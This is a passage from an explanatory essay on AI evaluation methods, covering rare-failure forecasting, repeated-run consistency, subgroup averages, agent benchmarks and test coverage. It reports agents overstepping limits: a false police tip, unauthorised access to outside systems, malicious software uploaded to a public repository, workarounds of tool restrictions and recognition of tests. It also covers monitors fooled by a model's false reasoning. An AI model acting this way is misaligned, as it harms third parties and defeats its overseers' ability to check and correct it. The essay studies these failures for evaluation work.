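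Most of that error came from differences between the test system and the live product, so realistic prompts alone are not enough. The method can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Counts of passes and failures don't show how likely each prompt was to produce a failure. Two prompts may both get safe replies even though the chance of a harmful reply was 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in a billion for the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

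The researchers estimated the elicitation probability of each query in a small test set, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful text. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises in a nearly straight line as ln n increases. The researchers therefore fitted a line to the points for the ten riskiest queries and extended it to larger n.

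An invented example shows what this means in practice.

| Riskiest query out of | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

The measured chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries shrank the exponent to two-thirds of its size. The forecast applies the same proportion to each further tenfold increase, giving exponents of −2.67 and then −1.78. An ordinary test of these 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures, yet under this forecast a deployment of 100,000 will probably include a query that produces the failure once in 60 tries.

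To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and compared them with results on much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

In a broader test across several sample sizes and four models, the team forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query. 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining 28% must have been off by far more. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

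Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, although it could give the same information in many other words. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. The forecasts were more accurate in this experiment, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The method also worked on queries that were not attacks. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various standing instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or similarly unwanted action in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model may act differently in a real task than it does when choosing from a list.

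Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk, since shallow readings can miss the layer in many lakes where the temperature drops suddenly. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on the pattern continuing well beyond the range anyone has checked. A line fitted to ten queries also depends heavily on which queries were sampled. Since the test and deployment queries came from the same source, the experiments do not show how well the forecasts work when attackers change their methods.

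Later research confirms that a safe first reply can be misleading. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when each was sent once, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% when each was sent 10,000 times. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so a test with one reply per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

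With so many samples, even a very accurate grader can report failures that did not occur. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests through error alone. Such errors probably do not explain the result for Llama, because the grader used for Llama flagged a harmful reply to only 17.9% of requests with another model, Olmo 3 7B.

Estimates of rare failures also depend on which prompts researchers assume people will send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies to machine-generated prompts. Their estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They describe their figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as rates in real use.

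### Tasks that succeed only sometimes

Some failures are intermittent, so a model may succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent run, it succeeds in all k runs with probability p^k and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers average these probabilities over the tasks in a suite and call the results pass^k and pass@k.

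An average score cannot distinguish occasional failures on every task from constant failure on a few. If model A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both average 90%.

| | Average | At least one success in eight runs | Eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

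Model B is easier to manage, because a company can find the tasks it can't do and give them to a person. Model A is better for work that someone can check and repeat, but a customer who relies on it for eight routine requests has less than an even chance of getting all eight done. The 43% is the lowest possible figure for a model that averages 90%. For one that averages 99%, the minimum is 92%, so this kind of unreliability shrinks as average scores approach 100%.

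The all-k measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service benchmark. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and changes records in a database. The grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The customer's wording varies between runs, so repeating a task tests whether the agent can handle the same request phrased slightly differently.

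The evaluator estimates the measure by running each task several times and calculating what share of the possible groups of k runs contain only successes. For example, if a task succeeds in four out of five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 3 is 40%.

On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on average, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed sometimes or always on others.

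Current agents are much stronger but still inconsistent. *E-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models in July on tasks that require exact changes to the data in software products. The best, Kimi-K3, completed 87.62% of tasks at least once in three runs and 58.82% in all three, so it solved nearly 29% of the tasks in some runs but not others. GPT-5.5 completed 82.97% at least once and 57.59% in all three.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied how consistency changed over time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from τ-bench and GAIA (a set of research and file-handling tasks). Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, model A in the example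 above would score 0.64 and model B would score 1.

Consistency remained low for all the models. A broader reliability score also covers reworded instructions, faulty tools and the agent's confidence in its own work. This score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even though accuracy rose considerably. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

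These results come from only two benchmarks, with a single set of tools and instructions for each. For τ-bench, the team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so that score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

### Averages that hide a failing group

An average over different kinds of tasks or users can also hide where the failures are, as in the earlier example of the model that is nearly useless in Swahili. This happens in the original τ-bench results, where the overall score is the average of the retail and airline scores.

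| Model | Average | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39.5% | 34.7% | 44.2% |
| Mistral Large | 26.6% | 22.4% | 30.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 24.7% | 31.6% | 17.7% |

An airline that looked only at the average would have thought GPT-4o almost nine points better than Claude 3 Opus, although the two were practically tied on airline tasks. It would also have preferred Mistral Large to Mixtral 8x22B, although Mixtral 8x22B scored nine points higher on those tasks. Errors in the airline tasks make these scores less certain, but the average doesn't show how the models compare on airline tasks.

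Languages and dialects raise the same problem, often with much smaller groups of prompts. If 20 of 1,000 test prompts are in one dialect and the model fails half of them, its overall score falls by only one percentage point. Even if it passes all 20, the upper limit on its failure rate in that dialect is about 14%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take 1,000 clean trials in that dialect alone. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts τ-bench so that evaluators can test agents directly in Southeast Asian languages.

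Reporting results for more groups also produces more false alarms. Among 20 groups that a model serves equally well, one will often score unusually low by chance. A developer who finds a low score should test that group again on new items before concluding that the model serves it poorly.

### The case for small tests

Repeated runs are expensive. Yao and colleagues put the cost of a single run of the 115 retail tasks at about $200, so eight runs for one version of one model would have cost around $1,600. A developer who compares dozens of versions may reasonably prefer to spend the money on a wider range of tasks.

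Small samples are often enough to show what a model usually does. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 replies from Llama 3.1 8B to each harmful prompt and recorded whether most of them were safe. A single reply matched this majority 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 95% of the time.

A prompt that got nine harmful replies out of 20 would still count as "safe" under a majority verdict. The model's usual behavior is the wrong thing to measure when a failure does damage even once, such as an agent sending the police a false tip.

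The number of trials should therefore depend on how rare a failure the evaluator needs to rule out. Kaur calculates how many trials it takes before a model with a given failure rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean run.

| Failure rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Kaur concludes that existing safety benchmarks are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate.

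A developer with a limited budget can run most of a suite once and repeat only the items where a failure would be serious. For example, it could run 50 descriptions of medical emergencies 60 times each, for 3,000 trials in total. If none failed, the developer could be fairly confident that the model rarely fails on those 50 descriptions, but would know much less about how it responds when other patients describe the same emergencies differently.

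## Agents: actions the score ignores and behaviour that changes under test

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. Most agent benchmarks grade the outcome, such as whether the repaired code passes its tests or the database ends up with the right booking. An agent can reach a good outcome through bad actions, which the outcome score does not record.

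### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

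An obvious example task for a tip page is to submit a tip. A grader that checked only whether the form went through would have passed the submission even if the tip was false.

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

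Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic found most of these cases in a transcript review that began in July. Anthropic first reviewed cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It then extended the review to tests that deliberately gave Claude access so that graders could score it on real-world tasks. Those scores measured how Claude did on the task, whereas Anthropic was reviewing the transcripts for unintended contact with real systems.

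The cybersecurity tests had produced more serious incidents. In September, Anthropic described four in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is some evidence that the search works, but a search with only a 50% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like.

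Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe and says their real-world impact was minimal. That is plausible for a tip that went to a spam folder. But Rijo points out that the report doesn't give the number of cases, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The review was also still under way.

Agents can take unintended actions in a substantial share of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people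 and organisations. A score based only on whether the model retrieved the data would not have revealed these actions.

Anthropic has since cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing how it trains Claude. Anthropic's earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

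Cutting access protects outsiders but makes tests less realistic. A mock website contains only the opportunities for misbehaviour that its builders thought of, and a model may more easily recognise it as part of a test.

### Why stopping costs points

Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Pass-or-fail scoring favors this for the same reason that accuracy favors guessing. An agent that stops scores 0, so breaking a rule to finish the task can raise its score but not lower it.

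Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks, ten of which they cannot complete without breaking a rule.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed within the rules | 80 | 80 |
| Completed by breaking a rule | 0 | 8 |
| Stopped and reported the obstacle | 10 | 0 |
| Failed | 10 | 12 |
| Score | 80% | 88% |

Agent B's whole lead comes from breaking rules. If each violation counted as −1 instead of 1, agent B would score 72 and agent A would still score 80. But someone has to detect the violations first, either with a program that checks for forbidden actions or by reading the transcripts.

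### One score for different failures

There is still a good case for grading outcomes. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) do so in *Act As a Real Researcher* to leave agents free to solve a task in their own way. Partial credit for particular steps could penalise a sound approach that the test's writers had not expected.

One benchmark has 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might get, such as reviewing a manuscript or checking a dataset. Each task has about six checks on average, and an agent succeeds only if it passes all of them. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in a simple agent program, succeeded at 68.3% of the tasks but passed 89.7% of the checks.

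Failed runs still passed between 52% and 66% of their checks on average, depending on the model and agent program. For a task with six checks, that means missing about two requirements, or about three with the weakest combinations. The paper's interpretation, that agents do most of a task and miss a single requirement, therefore seems too generous.

According to the paper, a run might fail because the agent misunderstood the task, edited the wrong file, stopped too early, followed misleading evidence or broke an explicit research rule. Each of these failures would need a different remedy, but they all get a zero on the main score.

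In one task, a supervisor asks the agent to change an accuracy of 0.71 in a results file to 0.85 because the hypothesis predicted a higher figure. Eight of 20 combinations passed every check. The other 12 may include agents that falsified the number and agents that refused but explained themselves poorly. Some might have refused properly in words the grader did not expect, because the tests rely heavily on matching text patterns, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

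Reporting the share of checks passed would help, but it weights trivial and vital checks equally. Another task asks for a review of a manuscript with fabricated data, in which all the results end in the same decimal digits. Nearly every combination of model and program missed the fabrication and criticised smaller problems. One that used Claude Opus 4.7 missed it but still came close to many of the scoring criteria. The same model caught it when run in another program, Claude Code.

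Public leaderboards usually leave out what an agent did during a task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)* lists accuracy and cost for each benchmark, including 56.36% on GAIA for $130.81. These figures help readers compare agents on price, but they would be the same if the agent had sent a few false forms along the way. The page also shows 0.00% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, for $232.36. The model may have been unable to do the work, or something may have been wrong with the set-up, and readers would need the logs to tell which.

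### Noticing a problem and reporting success

Many systems also rely on a model's own report of whether it succeeded. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, used 30 pairs of mechanics problems to test how reliable such reports are. In each pair, one problem was solvable and the other was identical except for one value or assumption that made it physically impossible. Each reply had to include a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed.

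One pair of problems describes a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. Under the given loads, the left end of the beam lifts by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that end 2.84 mm lower than before. GPT-6 Astra noticed the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also noticed it, but set the gauge reading aside, solved the rest of the problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

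Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, gave 90 replies to impossible problems, and 12 of those replies did not reject the problem. All 12 mentioned the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected problem. Six of those 11 disclosed the correction in the structured answer's section for reasons, and the other five disclosed it only in the surrounding text. A program that read only the status in the structured answer would have treated every one as solved.

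The seriousness of this failure is debatable. An engineer who reads the whole reply learns about the bad gauge and also gets a usable answer, which may be better than a refusal. The models also had no way to report "solved after correcting the data", so the answer format caused part of the problem. Yang and Wang retested four models with the status "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked the models to name and explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three solved fewer of the valid ones.

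The pattern may not be typical either, because eight of the 11 corrected answers came from variants of the beam problem. On a set of simpler problems, the same three models missed 23 flaws and mentioned only 11 of them. AI raters judged whether a reply had mentioned the flaw.

How well a model solved ordinary problems did not reliably predict whether it would reject impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only seven. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 valid versions of them, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Without the valid versions, an evaluator might have credited it with finding ten flaws.

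A problem is harder to catch when the agent's reply doesn't mention it. Suppose an agent has to summarise five files, cannot find one, and hands in a summary of the other four without saying so. The report looks finished, so the reader has little reason to ask whether the agent found all the files.

### When a model recognises a test

Some tests are easy to recognise. In one task from the research-intern benchmark, a senior researcher orders the agent to publish the only significant result out of 12 and hide the rest. The instructions also name the statistical correction under which that result is no longer significant. A model that behaves well here may be responding to the hint, or to the obvious test of its honesty.

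Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, describes a test suite that gave the model opportunities for extreme misconduct, such as attempting a murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that it withheld the full results because the model had often written that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done the same. Anthropic suspected that Haiku 4.5 also recognised the test in runs where it did not say so.

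Readers would have taken a low murder rate in the suite as good news, so Anthropic was right not to present the results as an ordinary pass. The large number of prompts would not have helped, because they were all variants of three scenarios. Still, Anthropic could have published the results with the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, and let readers judge how much to discount them.

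The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't include everything that influences the model's behaviour. Evaluators can also ask the model whether it thought the situation was real, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, for patterns associated with recognising a test.

Anthropic used all three methods in its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents. The danger in those incidents was that a model would mistake the real world for a test. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

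In its first report, in July, Anthropic had largely accepted this explanation. In September it wrote that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". Further tests had given it reasons for doubt:

- When Anthropic showed the results of individual actions to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier transcript, they were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.
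- In answer to follow-up questions, the model sometimes acknowledged that its actions might have had real consequences. Its answers were inconsistent, though, and changed with what it was told about who would see them.
- Its activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue the task. The evidence does not prove that the model knew it was on the real internet.

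### Recognising a test is not the same as acting on it

A model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have done otherwise. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test. Let f₁ be its failure rate in those runs and f₂ its failure rate when it treats the situation as real. Then

observed failure rate = r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₂

Suppose the model treats 80% of the runs as a test.

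| Failure rate when it suspects a test | Failure rate when it thinks the situation is real | Observed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 5% | 25% |

In the first row, the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so the test overstates how well it behaves in real use. In the second, recognizing the test doesn't change its behaviour. In the third, the model is less careful when it thinks nothing is real, so the test makes it look more dangerous than it would be in real use, provided it can tell that real use is real.

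To find out whether f₁ and f₂ differ, the evaluator has to change how real the situation looks while keeping the task the same. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives at best a rough minimum for r and doesn't show whether f₁ and f₂ differ. Comparing runs with and without such a mention isn't enough either, because the most artificial scenarios may also be the ones in which any model would behave differently.

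Anthropic did something close to this by restarting its models from points within the incident transcripts and editing the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An evaluator who looked only at its reasoning would have overestimated the effect of the edits.

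Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence, going ahead much less often when there were added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In its incident, it had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A test that measured only whether the model could tell real targets from simulated ones would have missed that mistaken assumption.

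An internal research model eventually identified its targets as real systems and stopped the attack immediately, so it seemed to behave best of the three. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs.

### Interpreting the newer models' results

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not led it to expect misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has now added one to its tests.

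In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The apparent improvement is large and agrees with Anthropic's finding that biased reasoning has generally become less common in its released models, but the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

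A model that attacks a fake company after correctly working out that it is fake has not harmed anyone, but it would be dangerous if it also mistook a real company for a fake one. The simulation cannot show whether it would make that mistake, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The rate at which these models would attack real systems could be far above or far below 30%.

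An automated monitor can make the same mistake as the model it is checking. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts, those that relied on the model's written reasoning caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's claim that the environment was simulated as true. When the model's reasoning rests on a false premise, a report of no problems from such a monitor is weak evidence, so the evaluator also needs to check what the agent did and which systems it reached.

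## Finding the failures a suite does not ask about

Anthropic's models had already attacked real systems before the company added a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting evidence about what was real. Evaluators can look for such gaps earlier by comparing their tests with a list of possible failures, checking what each benchmark actually measures, analyzing past results, or using new questions to search for failures.

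### Comparing the tests with a list

The simplest method is to list the behaviors that matter, mark which tests measure each one, and look for behaviors that no test measures. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) does this for 15 agent benchmarks and six aspects of behavior. A benchmark gets a 2 if it scores an aspect directly, a 1 if its tasks involve the aspect but it doesn't score it separately, and a 0 otherwise. For example, SWE-bench Verified gets a 1 for control decisions. An agent fixing a bug may need to ask about a vague request, but the score doesn't record whether it asked.

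| Aspect | Benchmarks scoring 2 | Scoring 1 | Scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Security, such as ignoring malicious text in a tool's output | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Diagnosing where a run went wrong | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Control decisions: when to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Memory and state | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 6 | 9 |

None of the 15 benchmarks in the paper's table scores efficiency directly, so an agent that takes 60 steps over a ten-step job can still get full marks. But this finding depends on which benchmarks the table includes. The paper's text counts OSWorld-Human, which studies this problem, among the 15, while the table has a different benchmark in its place. In OSWorld-Human, a score of 42.5% on computer tasks fell to 17.4% under a strict measure that accounted for the number of steps. The table's scores are also the two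 researchers' own judgments, which nobody else has repeated.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took their list from the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The code names 13 capabilities and nine tendencies to consider when assessing the most powerful general-purpose models. The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. The model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

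On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance (a question could have several labels). Only 31 questions in the whole collection were about cyberattacks, and five were about autonomy. None were about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

Tests for such things may exist despite these zeros. The team left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and its collection does not include developers' confidential tests. In its survey of developers' documents, the team found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but these are not among the six benchmarks either.

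The hallucination figure, though, is too high, because it includes ordinary factual questions labeled as tests of hallucination. More than 80% of the questions with that label come from MMLU. MMLU is multiple-choice and has no option to abstain, so it cannot distinguish a model that invents facts from one that is forced to guess.

Checking a suite against a list of failures reveals a missing test only if the list includes that failure. Checking against OpenAI's own Model Spec would have revealed the missing sycophancy test. The EU list has no entry for sycophancy, though an auditor might file it under misalignment with human intent. It is hard to imagine anyone listing GPT-5.4's "calculator hacking" with the web browser before a model had done it.

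### Reviewing what benchmarks claim to measure

Matching tests to a list also fails if a benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues looked for this problem in a review of 445 benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, used a language model to discard unsuitable ones, and divided the rest among 29 experts. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its creators concluded.

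Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

This kind of review can find a gap without running a model. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on a benchmark built from them do not show whether a model makes mistakes with larger numbers.

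The review makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
- Remove other influences on the score, such as a difficult answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, not just those that are easy to collect.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Check whether models have seen the items in training, and keep some items private.
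- Use statistics to compare models.
- Study the errors models make, to see whether they come from the ability in question or from something else.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

Error analysis is probably the most useful of these for finding gaps, but even good benchmarks often lack it. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid, but its creators published no analysis of errors. Other researchers later sorted the mistakes into types, which helped them improve models.

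The experts judged papers, and a well-argued paper can describe a poor test. They also disagreed fairly often. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers, so it misses many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. It also starts from each benchmark's stated purpose, so it can't identify a failure that no benchmark is meant to cover.

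### Learning the structure from results

Researchers can find related test items by comparing which models pass and fail each one, instead of relying on descriptions of the items. If the same models fail a chemistry question and a programming task, both failures may come from the same weakness, even though people would be unlikely to put the two items in the same category.

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, used this idea to group tasks:

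1. Record whether each of 18 models passed each of 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks.
2. Keep the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed.
3. Fill in missing results with each model's average.
4. Group tasks with similar patterns of passes and failures, giving a little weight to similar wording.
5. Have a language model name each group after reading a few examples.

This produced 25 groups, most of which mixed tasks from several benchmarks. Saban then tested whether the groups could speed up the diagnosis of a new model by using only a few tasks to rank them from the model's weakest to its strongest. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the estimated ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.81 with the full ranking, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks and 0.64 for 50 spread across the original benchmarks. With 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks worked about as well.

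The comparison favors the method because the ranking it has to recover is of its own groups. Also, 55.2% of the results were missing and had to be filled in. Still, grouping can expose faults that a list of topics would not. In a set of 630 attacks on agents, one group revealed a weakness in the grader, which was a model judge. The success rate it reported for those attacks differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from what the code had actually done.

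A single item can also depend on several abilities. *BenchMIRT*, from the research institute Ai2, tries to separate them using item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives the standard formula. With two abilities, it is

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels of the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the item depends on each, and d is how easy the item is. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability.

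Suppose an item in a safety benchmark depends mostly on reasoning, with a₁ = 1.5 for reasoning, a₂ = 0.2 for safety and d = −0.5. A model that reasons well but is unsafe (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = −1) passes with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. A safe model that reasons badly (θ₁ = −1, θ₂ = 1) passes with probability σ(−1.8), or 14%. On a benchmark made up of such items, the unsafe model would appear much safer than the safe one.

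Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) estimated these quantities from the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. The program had no information about what each benchmark was for. It found two main abilities, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety.

Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but scores on the bias test BBQ correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. One of its questions concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can fail it by mixing the two up. A developer who saw a low BBQ score might therefore try to reduce bias in a model whose main problem was reading comprehension.

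WMDP tests models for dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models score higher if they lack the knowledge or refuse to reveal it, so a weak model can look safe because it knows little. WMDP scores had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning.

Ai2 got the same two abilities each time it repeated the analysis, but smaller collections may not support this method. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted two or three abilities to each of 15 smaller benchmarks, and the estimates mostly did not settle on stable values. The abilities found also depend on which benchmarks are included. Ten of Ai2's 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite and the other six tested reasoning, so it is not surprising that the two abilities were safety and reasoning. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier.

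Neither method can reveal a failure that no item triggers. Suppose two travel assistants get the same grade on every item in a suite, but one books a hotel without asking whenever a flight is late, and no item involves a late flight. Any method that works from the grades has identical data for the two assistants, so it can't tell them apart, however many models and items it includes. *FailureScope* also drops every task that all the leading models passed, so it misses any failure that the grader wrongly passed for all of them.

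### A geometric estimate of what is missing

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tries to calculate how much a suite leaves out, using the suite's own scores. The idea comes from stereology, the study of inferring a solid's shape from slices or projections. Wang treats a model's abilities as a solid in many dimensions and each benchmark score as one measurement of the solid's width.

The first step is to count how many independent things a suite measures:

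effective number = k²/(λ₁² + … + λₖ²)

k is the number of benchmarks, and the λs are the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix, which give the amount of variation in each independent direction. For 12 unrelated benchmarks, every λ is 1 and the effective number is 144/12, or 12. If all 12 are perfectly correlated, one λ is 12, the rest are 0, and the effective number is 1. For 12 real benchmarks and the better half of the models on a public leaderboard, Wang gets 4.8. For all the models together the figure is only 2.1, so it depends on who takes the tests as well as on the tests.

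Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, different models ranked first on the two sets. This result doesn't depend on geometry, and it is a good reason to distrust a narrow lead. However, the top models' scores were so close that even a small difference between the sets could change their order.

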